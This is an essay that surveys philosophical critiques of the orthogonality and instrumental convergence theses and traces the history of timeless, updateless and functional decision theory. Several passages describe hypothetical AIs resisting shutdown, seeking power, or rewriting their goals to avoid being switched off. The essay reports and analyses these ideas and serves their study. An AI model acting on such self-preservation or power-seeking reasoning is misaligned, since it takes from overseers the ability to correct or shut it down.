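In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, published in Ratio in 2022, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to how Bostrom and others use the orthogonality thesis. The usual argument for existential risk also assumes that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control. Müller and Cannon think this assumption requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, but that orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals. If they are right, the argument is invalid. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in a 2021 preprint that the standard argument holds despite this distinction. Bostrom's paper also contains a possible answer. He chose the instrumental definition to predict what powerful systems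 would do, whether or not they count as fully rational. The dispute depends on whether instrumental intelligence alone would be enough for an AI to escape human control.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI with a practical reason to change its final goal. A paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and lets them check the change. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they shut it down.

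Whether an AI changes its goals to win trust depends on its surroundings. An AI far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need anyone's trust and can keep its original goal. Among many equally powerful competitors, AIs might give up almost all of their original goals and end up with nearly the same ones. Miller and colleagues therefore separate a strong thesis, on which almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, on which each such pair is compatible in some environment. They reject only the strong thesis, and the title of their article in *Philosophies* later that year specifies the "Strong Orthogonality Thesis". Bostrom could largely accept their conclusion, since he had already listed winning others' trust as a reason for an agent to change its goals.

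### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tested instrumental convergence with a mathematical model. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. Each possible world *W* gets a number *D*(*W*), which measures how well that world would satisfy her. He treats these numbers as random and makes three assumptions:

1. The expected value of *D*(*W*) is the same for every world.
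2. *D*(*W*) is as likely to be a given amount above that value as the same amount below it.
3. Learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, with *D*(*W*) as the utility of each world.

If Sia faces a one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. Every set of desires that favours *A* has a mirror image that favours *B*, and the assumptions make the two sets equally likely. So if her options are to exterminate humanity or leave it alone, she is no more likely to prefer the first than the second.

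With three or more options, a bias appears. Suppose also that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then σ multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds it could lead to. For example, one act might lead to a single world for certain, while each of two others leads to one of four worlds with equal probability, with no world in common:

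- Certain act: σ × √(1²) = σ
- Each uncertain act: σ × √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5σ

The value of the certain act varies more, so it is more often the best of the three and more often the worst. Sia chooses it about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%, so she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list, because the results of acquiring new technology or greater intelligence may be especially hard to predict.

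Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices, one of them towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. She compares the better of two worlds with a single world. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better option two times in three.

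The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, and the values of all ten come from the same distribution, she will wait nine times in ten. But the bias can also favour a dangerous act. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice each time she survives. Roulette leads to more possible later choices, so the bias favours it even though it may kill her.

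Gallow mainly criticizes Bostrom for inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. The biases he finds make some acts more likely than others, but those acts may still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to choose either. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

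Gallow also posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on LessWrong for comments before it appeared in Philosophical Studies. One reader objected to the third assumption, arguing that an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly. Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of and asked what a better one would be. The later version keeps the assumption, so its exact results apply only to agents whose desires have no such pattern.

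Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge even the goal that did best in Gallow's model, keeping one's desires. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that an agent is not instrumentally irrational for dropping a goal, because instrumental rationality requires it to pursue the goals it has, and it no longer has that one. A reader on LessWrong thought this was a dispute about words. He was worried about agents that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, which would resist losing that concern whatever philosophers call it.

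### Sharadin on what promotes a goal

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) approaches the thesis through the philosophy of reasons. On a widely held view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's argument then depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so Sharadin asks what "promotes" means.

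On the natural view, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but philosophers have struggled to say what the act should be compared with. Suppose the comparison is with doing nothing, and a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing then fails to promote the applicant's goal, because it can't make success more likely than it would be if the applicant did nothing. Sharadin's solution is to compare an act with a specific alternative, so that promoting a goal always means doing one thing *rather than* another.

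Sharadin uses this to challenge Bostrom's argument. He accepts that acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but he says this gives an agent a dangerous reason only if it must choose between the two. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be more worrying, but he denies that doing so promotes almost any goal. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. He argues that the main alternative account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely, doesn't support Bostrom's argument either.

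Bostrom's example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips may be a counterexample to the claim that agents have reason to acquire more resources. One reply is that the agent could use extra resources to check its work again or guard against interference, which would often raise its chance of success slightly. This reply works only if acquiring the resources has almost no downside for the agent, and even then the agent's reason to acquire them is very weak. Sharadin argues in a companion paper that any such reasons are likely to be very weak.

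### Theorems about power

Researchers close to the forums tried to prove the instrumental convergence thesis. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI presented their formal models of Omohundro's drives at an AI workshop in 2016. They had to assume a world divided into regions, with an agent allocating its resources among them.

The best-known results began as a 2019 forum post by Alexander Turner and Logan Smith, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. Turner and four co-authors published more developed versions of the theorems in 2021 at NeurIPS, a refereed machine-learning conference. Roughly, they define a state's power as the reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

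Optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves them fewer outcomes to choose from. Suppose a patient agent can shut down and remain in one state for ever, or keep running and settle in any of three others. If we assign four different rewards to these states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the cases, and the agent does better by staying on in the rest. The theorems generalise this to environments where one set of options contains a copy of another. Turner and his co-authors also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

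Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims about goals such as power:

- **Goal realization:** they would help many agents achieve their final goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** many agents are likely to pursue them.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** many agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Arguments for existential risk depend on the last claim, which the others do not establish. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

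He raises three objections to the theorems. The first is that they are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Resisting shutdown would help an AI that is already trying to disempower humanity, but this does not explain why it would try.

He also thinks a designer could exploit the theorems to remove the danger easily. The designer would replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but the defender would then have to give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

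Thorstad's last objection is that a result about most reward functions need not hold for actual agents. In his example, he prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. We can list many crimes he might commit instead, and most ways of shuffling his values among these outcomes would make him favour a crime, but it does not follow that he could easily have become a criminal. How an agent behaves depends on how it acquired its values, which the theorems leave out.

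In a forum discussion, a reader made a related criticism, that studying optimal behaviour was misguided because real agents are not optimal. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that the reader had been right.

Some writers give a more informal argument for catastrophic pursuit, based on how AI is trained. Developers may reward the wrong thing, or a system may learn a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in other situations. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will be extreme enough in more capable systems to lead to catastrophic pursuit. He told GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research.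 It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood the instruction as a person would, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own.

### Tarsney's partial defence

In the preprint *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He thinks they found gaps in the existing arguments without showing that agents will not seek power, and he sets out to prove a more general result.

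His agents choose between situations, each of which lets them bring about certain lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). An agent's utilities are random, but the assumptions about them are weaker than Gallow's. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probability of that assignment of utilities, that no region of possible utilities has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent, so the objection to Gallow's third assumption does not apply.

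Tarsney then compares four ways in which situation *X* can give an agent more power than situation *Y*:

| *X* gives more power than *Y* if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| *X* allows every lottery that *Y* allows, and others too | It is more likely to choose *X* than *Y* |
| *X* extends the lotteries available in *Y* in every direction | It almost certainly chooses *X* |
| *X* allows every lottery that *Y* allows, and others too, after we relabel the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose *X* as *Y* |
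| *X* extends the lotteries available in *Y* in every direction, after we relabel the outcomes | It is more likely to choose *X* than *Y* |

These results support some of Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died, so survival does not reduce its options. Free information does not reduce them either, because the agent can ignore it.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets Sia care about which act she performs, so two acts never lead to the same world. If Tarsney described outcomes that finely, the lotteries in one situation could never include those in another, and the first two rows would not apply. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might simply dislike seeking power, but suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think it equally likely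 to enjoy it.

Tarsney also proves an important limit. No measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent can choose between two kinds of influence:

- **Rule one out:** it eliminates one outcome, and each of the other three has probability 1/3.
- **Boost one:** it raises one outcome to probability 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/6.

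An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling that outcome out, and 5/6 by making another more likely. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/3 by ruling out another, and 1/2 by making its favourite more likely. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we cannot say which option gives more power in a sense that predicts behaviour.

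This matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in the model would want such power unless getting it required a very large sacrifice or the agent already expected to do well without it. The results predict much less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

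Tarsney does not claim that AIs will disempower people. Several agents can have absolute power over the same outcome. For example, if friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, and Tarsney leaves open when gaining power requires taking it from others. He also does not defend the assumption that real AIs will have anything like random goals.

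### The versions with defenders in journals

The version of the orthogonality thesis with the clearest support in journals is still the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom defended it in 2012, and Miller and colleagues kept it while rejecting a stronger version. The claim that a superintelligence's goals will be like a random draw has mostly been assumed, not argued for, and Gallow accepts it only for the sake of argument.

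Journal authors writing on instrumental convergence mostly defend the claim that some means are useful for many ends. Thorstad points out that Leonard Dung states the thesis this way in his 2024 paper in *AI and Society*, which argues that AI may soon disempower humanity. Gallow's article supports a few modest claims about what agents will do. The claim that most agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe needs further premises about the goals that training produces.

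Some philosophers who take the danger seriously now accept much of this criticism. In *AI Survival Stories*, a reply to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) cite Gallow and agree that the force of instrumental convergence arguments "remains under investigation". They compare AIs to countries, which may seek power without trying to destroy all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about their rivals' people.

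## Decision theory on LessWrong, 2007–2015

Functional decision theory grew out of two theories that writers on LessWrong developed in 2009. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT). Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had earlier designed the digital currency b-money, proposed what soon became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Neither published his theory in a philosophy journal, so readers had to learn the theories from posts, long comment threads and an unfinished report.

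### A rule that an AI would keep

Yudkowsky wanted a decision rule for an AI that can inspect and rewrite its own code. Such an AI can use its current rule to judge whether a different one would serve it better. A rule is reflectively consistent if an AI that follows it would choose to keep it. Yudkowsky argued that causal decision theory (CDT) is not reflectively consistent.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a 2014 MIRI technical report by Soares and Fallenstein, describes an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The copy has not yet been made, and the AI knows that any change it makes to its own code now will also be in the copy. If it leaves its code alone, both will defect and it will get 1.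 If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT itself favours the change.

Once the copy exists, the same AI has no reason to change, because it now treats the copy's choice as something it cannot affect. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the AI defects whatever *p* is. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in a 2009 comment. An AI that dropped CDT at 7 a.m. would behave differently towards anyone who read its code after 7, but it would still take both boxes against a predictor who had read the code five seconds before 7.

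Designers therefore can't rely on such an AI to repair its own rule. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger with a blackmail case. A researcher who has the AI's original code can release a virus that will cost the AI $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. The virus would hurt him too, so he will release it only if the original code shows that the AI would pay. An AI that follows CDT reasons that nothing it does now can change what he concludes from that code, and that if the virus comes, paying will be $50 million cheaper than refusing. If it were sure the threat was coming, it would even spend $49 million to stop anyone from changing it to refuse, although the researcher would never have threatened an AI whose original code led it to refuse.

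### Parfit's hitchhiker

In July 2009 Yudkowsky introduced his theory to LessWrong in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, using a problem named after Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is selfish and very good at reading faces. He will take the traveller to town only if he expects the traveller to pay him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. The traveller is also selfish and has no way to make a binding promise.

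Suppose that the traveller values survival at $1,000,000 and that the driver reads people correctly 99% of the time:

- A traveller who would pay in town: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $100) + 0.01 × $0 = $989,901
- A traveller who would not pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

A traveller who follows CDT would not pay, because once he is in town he is safe and paying $100 gains him nothing. In the desert he may wish that he were going to pay, but the driver can see that he won't. A traveller who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) wouldn't pay either, because once in town he already knows he has been rescued.

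Many philosophers conclude that it would be rational to become a person who pays, but still irrational to pay. Yudkowsky thought this conceded too much. He argued that if a traveller would be glad to swap his decision rule for another, the rule is flawed.

### Controlling the output of a computation

A month later, Yudkowsky published his alternative in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. His one-sentence version is that you should choose as if you were deciding what "the abstract computation you implement" will return, both in your own case and wherever else a copy or simulation of it runs.

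Yudkowsky explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how both machines work, but has not done the sum, sees the one on Mars display 56,088. They can conclude that the one on Venus displays the same number, although neither machine affects the other. The standard tool for this kind of reasoning is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. On an ordinary causal graph, someone who knows the full starting state of both machines should learn nothing about one from the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown answer, with arrows to both displays.

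He treats decisions in the same way. The agent's decision procedure gets its own node, with arrows to the agent's act and to anything else that depends on the procedure's output, such as a prediction of the act. To evaluate an option, the agent sets that node to the option and works out what follows. In Yudkowsky's notation, the agent picks the act *A* with the highest value of

Σ *U*(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe),

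where the sum runs over outcomes *O*, and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would follow".

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the same computation as the choice, so an agent that follows TDT values the two options as it would under EDT and takes one box. The two theories differ on the smoking lesion. The output of a smoker's decision procedure can't affect whether they have the lesion, so under TDT they may as well smoke. In a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies of a TDT agent, the same output determines both moves, and both copies cooperate.

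*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), a Singularity Institute report, defends these answers at length. It also claims that an agent following EDT or CDT would choose to imitate one following TDT "on a large class of problems". Soares and Fallenstein show that this qualification is important, because an agent that starts with CDT will fix its behaviour only in problems that begin after it makes the change.

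Yudkowsky acknowledged other gaps in TDT. It covered cases in which other agents respond directly to the agent's choice, as the driver does, but not cases in which their choices depend on how the agent's choice depends on theirs, unless everyone's position is symmetrical. He also had no general method for drawing the graph when one computation reasons about another without running it.

A commenter on *Ingredients* soon found a case where an agent following TDT would want to abandon it. A player submits an AI to a prisoner's dilemma against AIs that follow TDT. Mutual cooperation gives each side 5 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one side defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each of the other AIs is equally likely to meet one of its own kind or the player's AI. Even if it knows that the player's AI will defect, cooperating gives it 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 on average, because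 its own kind will do whatever it does. Defecting gives it 1. The other AIs therefore cooperate, so the player gets 6 by submitting an AI that follows CDT, but only 5 by submitting one that follows TDT. Yudkowsky replied that this fell outside the class of problems he had meant, because the other AIs respond to how the player's AI decides as well as to what it does. His reply preserved the claim that TDT is reflectively consistent, but for a narrower class of problems.

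### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov had posted a harder problem for TDT in March 2009. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest and extremely accurate predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts you would have paid on tails. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed tails. Nesov specifies that you will never meet Omega again and that paying will change nothing else.

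Before the toss, a plan to pay on tails is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. After you see tails, the probability of heads is zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing.

An agent that follows TDT refuses to pay. It accepts that Omega's prediction depends on the output of its computation, but it also updates on what it has seen, which rules out the possibility in which it receives the $10,000. Yudkowsky thought the right answer was to pay, since an AI that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. He wrote that he could argue for this answer informally but had no general procedure that produced it.

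Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town, has also seen how things turned out. Yudkowsky believed that TDT tells him to pay, but some forum readers have doubted this. The answer depends on the order of reasoning. If the hitchhiker first asks what follows from his decision, he finds that people who refuse never reach town, but if he first takes it as given that he is in town, paying only costs him $100. Counterfactual mugging doesn't have this ambiguity, because the coin lands the same way whatever the agent would choose.

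| Theory the agent follows | Newcomb's problem | Hitchhiker, once in town | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Keeps the $100 | Keeps the $100 |
| EDT | Takes one box | Keeps the $100 | Keeps the $100 |
| TDT | Takes one box | Pays, according to Yudkowsky | Keeps the $100 |
| UDT | Takes one box | Pays | Pays |

The problem had precedents. Yudkowsky at first credited it to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* contains a related case. A reader noted that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007 a similar case devised by someone named Korff.

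### Dai's updateless theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm knows its own source code, receives all its memories and sensory data as input, and has to return an output. Dai treats the world as a larger program that runs this algorithm in various places, such as the AI's own body and a predictor that simulates the AI. The AI has preferences about how the whole program runs, and it returns the output that leads to the best results on average by those preferences.

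Dai wrote out counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, the two options give:

- Pay when asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse when asked: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

The difference is Nesov's $4,950. The AI gets this result because it uses its input to find the places in the program where its output matters and leaves the original probabilities unchanged, so it never sets the probability of the other side of the coin to zero. Omega need not be very accurate either. Paying costs $50 on average, and each percentage point added to the chance of a favourable prediction is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50, so paying is better if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

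Dai showed that an AI that ignores evidence in this way can still act as if it learns. In his example, an AI must estimate the chance that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. The best outputs are 1/2 for the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on, the same probabilities that an agent who updates would reach. The two methods differ only when what the AI would do after one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something else.

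In the original version, the AI chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai found a flaw in this approach in February 2010. Suppose two copies of an AI, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B without communicating, and win $10 each if they choose differently. Copy 1 has no reason to choose A over B unless it can expect copy 2 to choose B. Dai's revised AI chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", and then gives the output assigned to its own input.

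Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating. Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on possibly solving one of his open problems, but called the theory "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". Readers of Nesov's post had already raised objections. One imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If No-mega appears with probability *q* and Omega otherwise, a plan to pay Omega is worth (1 − *q*) × $4,950 and a plan to refuse *q* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *q* is below about 33%. An updateless agent has to use its probabilities from before it met either of them, and another reader asked why anyone should prefer old probabilities to better-informed ones. The usual reply was that if you want to be the kind of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when asked.

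The problem is harder still if Omega replaces the coin with an unknown binary digit of π, because the losing result was then mathematically certain all along. Dai's AI needs probabilities for such facts, and he simply assumed that it had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply them.

A long argument between Dai and Yudkowsky in the comments stalled on the same gap. Dai imagined two programmers whose AIs will meet in a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. Each programmer seems to do better by building an AI that defects. Yudkowsky answered that programmers who reason alike will build similar AIs, so each should treat the decisions as linked. Dai replied that somebody with different intuitions would build a defector and exploit everyone else. After about a hundred comments, another participant complained, "that's why you have to formalize things". Dai admitted,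 "This logical correlation stuff is hard to think about."

### Why neither theory became a paper

Yudkowsky wrote in July 2009 that explaining timeless decision theory would take a long series of posts, and that this was not a priority "unless someone offers to let me do a PhD thesis on it". He had said elsewhere on the forum that he would write such a thesis if he could do it without spending years in classes. Some readers suggested British research degrees, or publishing a book and applying for a doctorate based on it. Others pointed out that universities would normally require an undergraduate degree, which Yudkowsky did not have.

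In the meantime, Yudkowsky kept the central idea to himself. One reader compared this to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. Dai began his own post by saying there seemed to be "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish soon. Dai had independently reached much the same idea, and he asked why Yudkowsky had not explained it earlier and spared people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky replied that he had been saving it for a thesis and using it to test potential AI researchers. He published *Ingredients* six days after Dai's post.

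Dai did not want to write a paper either. He suggested recruiting academic decision theorists to work on the problem, but said he lacked the skill and patience for academic writing. A conference had once rejected a cryptography paper of his with what he called "nonsensical review comments". Years later he gave another reason: nobody had found a rigorous version of UDT without serious open problems.

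The 2010 report never gave the formal algorithm for timeless decision theory. One forum reader praised its prose and its explanation of why causal graphs are useful, but called it rambling and found no formal advance in it. Another, who complained about its 111 pages, skipped to the section on the timeless decision procedure and found that Yudkowsky had postponed the algorithm. The first version ended with a note that the manuscript was "cut off here" and a bibliography with one entry. A later version removed the note and added three pages of references, but little else.

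Readers disagreed about how well Yudkowsky's report dealt with earlier work. One complained that it failed to build on previous research and spent too long on standard material. Another replied that Yudkowsky had discussed EDT and CDT properly and that the report's real fault was its length. In July 2009, a commenter had told Yudkowsky that economists already studied one of his unsolved problems, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Any six can agree to take a sixth each, but two of them can always do better by joining the four who got nothing, a situation game theorists call an empty core.

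### Counterpossibles

By 2014 MIRI's researchers were writing for an academic audience. Soares and Fallenstein's report presents UDT as combining two ideas: choosing a whole plan in advance, which they trace partly to philosophers such as David Gauthier, and treating the choice as the output of an algorithm. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), a short version of the report, appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. It leaves out the argument for choosing plans in advance, perhaps for lack of space, and concentrates on the second idea, which nobody had managed to make precise.

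If an AI is a deterministic program, it can return only one output in a given situation. Asking what would happen if it returned another means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood, which makes the question a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method that could answer such questions in decision theory, and they examined two attempts at one.

One attempt extends Yudkowsky's graphs, but somebody has to draw them. A method for drawing them would have to recognise when two programs implement the same algorithm in different languages. It would also have to handle an opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and programs that resemble the agent's without referring to it. No one had a rule for how changing one program's output should change the others'.

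The other attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries each action and looks for a proof that if the agent takes that action, that outcome follows. It returns the first action for which it finds one. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it runs like this:

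1. It finds no proof that cooperating gives 3, because an agent that cooperates meets a cooperator and gets 2.
2. It finds no proof that defecting gives 3, because an agent that defects meets a defector and gets 1.
3. It finds a proof that cooperating gives 2, and returns "cooperate".

The procedure is impractical because it has to determine whether a proof exists at all, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted only a definition of the best choice. Their more serious objection is that the procedure can give the wrong answer. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure must find the best action for a program that always outputs Low. It can prove that the program does not output Medium. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it can also prove that if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3. If it tries Medium before High, it returns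 Medium.

Benson-Tilsen showed that this mistake cannot occur when the procedure evaluates its own choice. If the procedure could prove that it would not take some action, the false implication would lead it to take an action it had supposedly ruled out, or another with an equally good promised outcome. A consistent system of arithmetic does not allow this. The error remains when the procedure evaluates other programs. His result also does not help when the outcome depends on chance, because there may be no proof that an action leads to any particular result. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that UDT needed a better account of counterpossibles, but were unsure whether a satisfactory general account exists.

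## Functional decision theory before journal referees, 2017–2020

In 2017 researchers at MIRI gave their approach to decision theory a new name, functional decision theory (FDT), and wrote two papers about it for philosophers. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote one, which a philosophy journal rejected, and a referee later published his objections to it. Soares wrote the other with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, and The Journal of Philosophy published it in 2020.

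### Intervening on the algorithm

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations as input and returns an act. An agent that follows FDT asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" When it compares two outputs, it also compares everything else that depends on the function's output, such as a prediction somebody made yesterday about what the agent would do.

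They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on it in this sense, like the two calculators in Yudkowsky's earlier example. Ordinary causation is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the answer to the sum just as the display does. Correlation alone is not enough. Calculators in Paris and Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

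The formulas for causal decision theory (CDT) and FDT look much alike. Each tells the agent to pick the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

- CDT: E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *V* is utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, *P* is its probabilities and *G* is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one node of the graph to a chosen value and updates only the nodes downstream of it. A CDT agent sets the node for its physical act, while an FDT agent sets the node for the output of its decision function. Both the act and any accurate prediction of it are downstream of that output, so an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

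Observations also play a different role in the two formulas. A CDT agent conditions on its observation *x*, while an FDT agent, like one following Dai's updateless theory, uses *x* only to determine which output it is choosing. This second difference leads to FDT's most disputed advice.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. If both are full, an agent that follows CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT) takes everything, because it can see that the million is there, while an agent that follows FDT leaves the $1,000.

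Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving it:

1. CDT and EDT agents who knew in advance that they would face this problem would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, they argue, it is also rational to act as if you had.
2. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold so as not to see the boxes, but a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something.
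3. Agents who leave the $1,000 almost always find a full box, and agents who would take it almost always find an empty one.

They rely most on the third. They also point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think the traveller should pay.

One reply is that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems are unfair in this way. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who gives money only to agents who follow that theory. But they think Newcomb's problem is fair, because its predictor responds to what agents will do and not to how they decide.

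The formula has a large gap, because it still relies on counterpossibles, or reasoning from mathematical falsehoods. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by assuming that the agent already has the right graph *G*, and say that working out how to build one is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the paper with Levinstein, says in a footnote that uncertainty about mathematics and reasoning from mathematical falsehoods are separate problems. Logical induction addresses only the first.

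### Schwarz's referee report

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal he does not name. He writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz normally keeps his reports private, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining support among philosophers.

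He also thinks the theory is wrong, but he did not count this against the paper, since published arguments rarely convince him either. In his view, a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard. His post lists six complaints from the report:

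1. Yudkowsky and Soares switch between two questions: what would happen if the agent took one box, and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose the agent can see that the second box is empty. In ordinary English, she would get nothing if she took only that box, yet they suggest that she would get a million. Schwarz advised them to drop such claims and use only the question about what FDT recommends.
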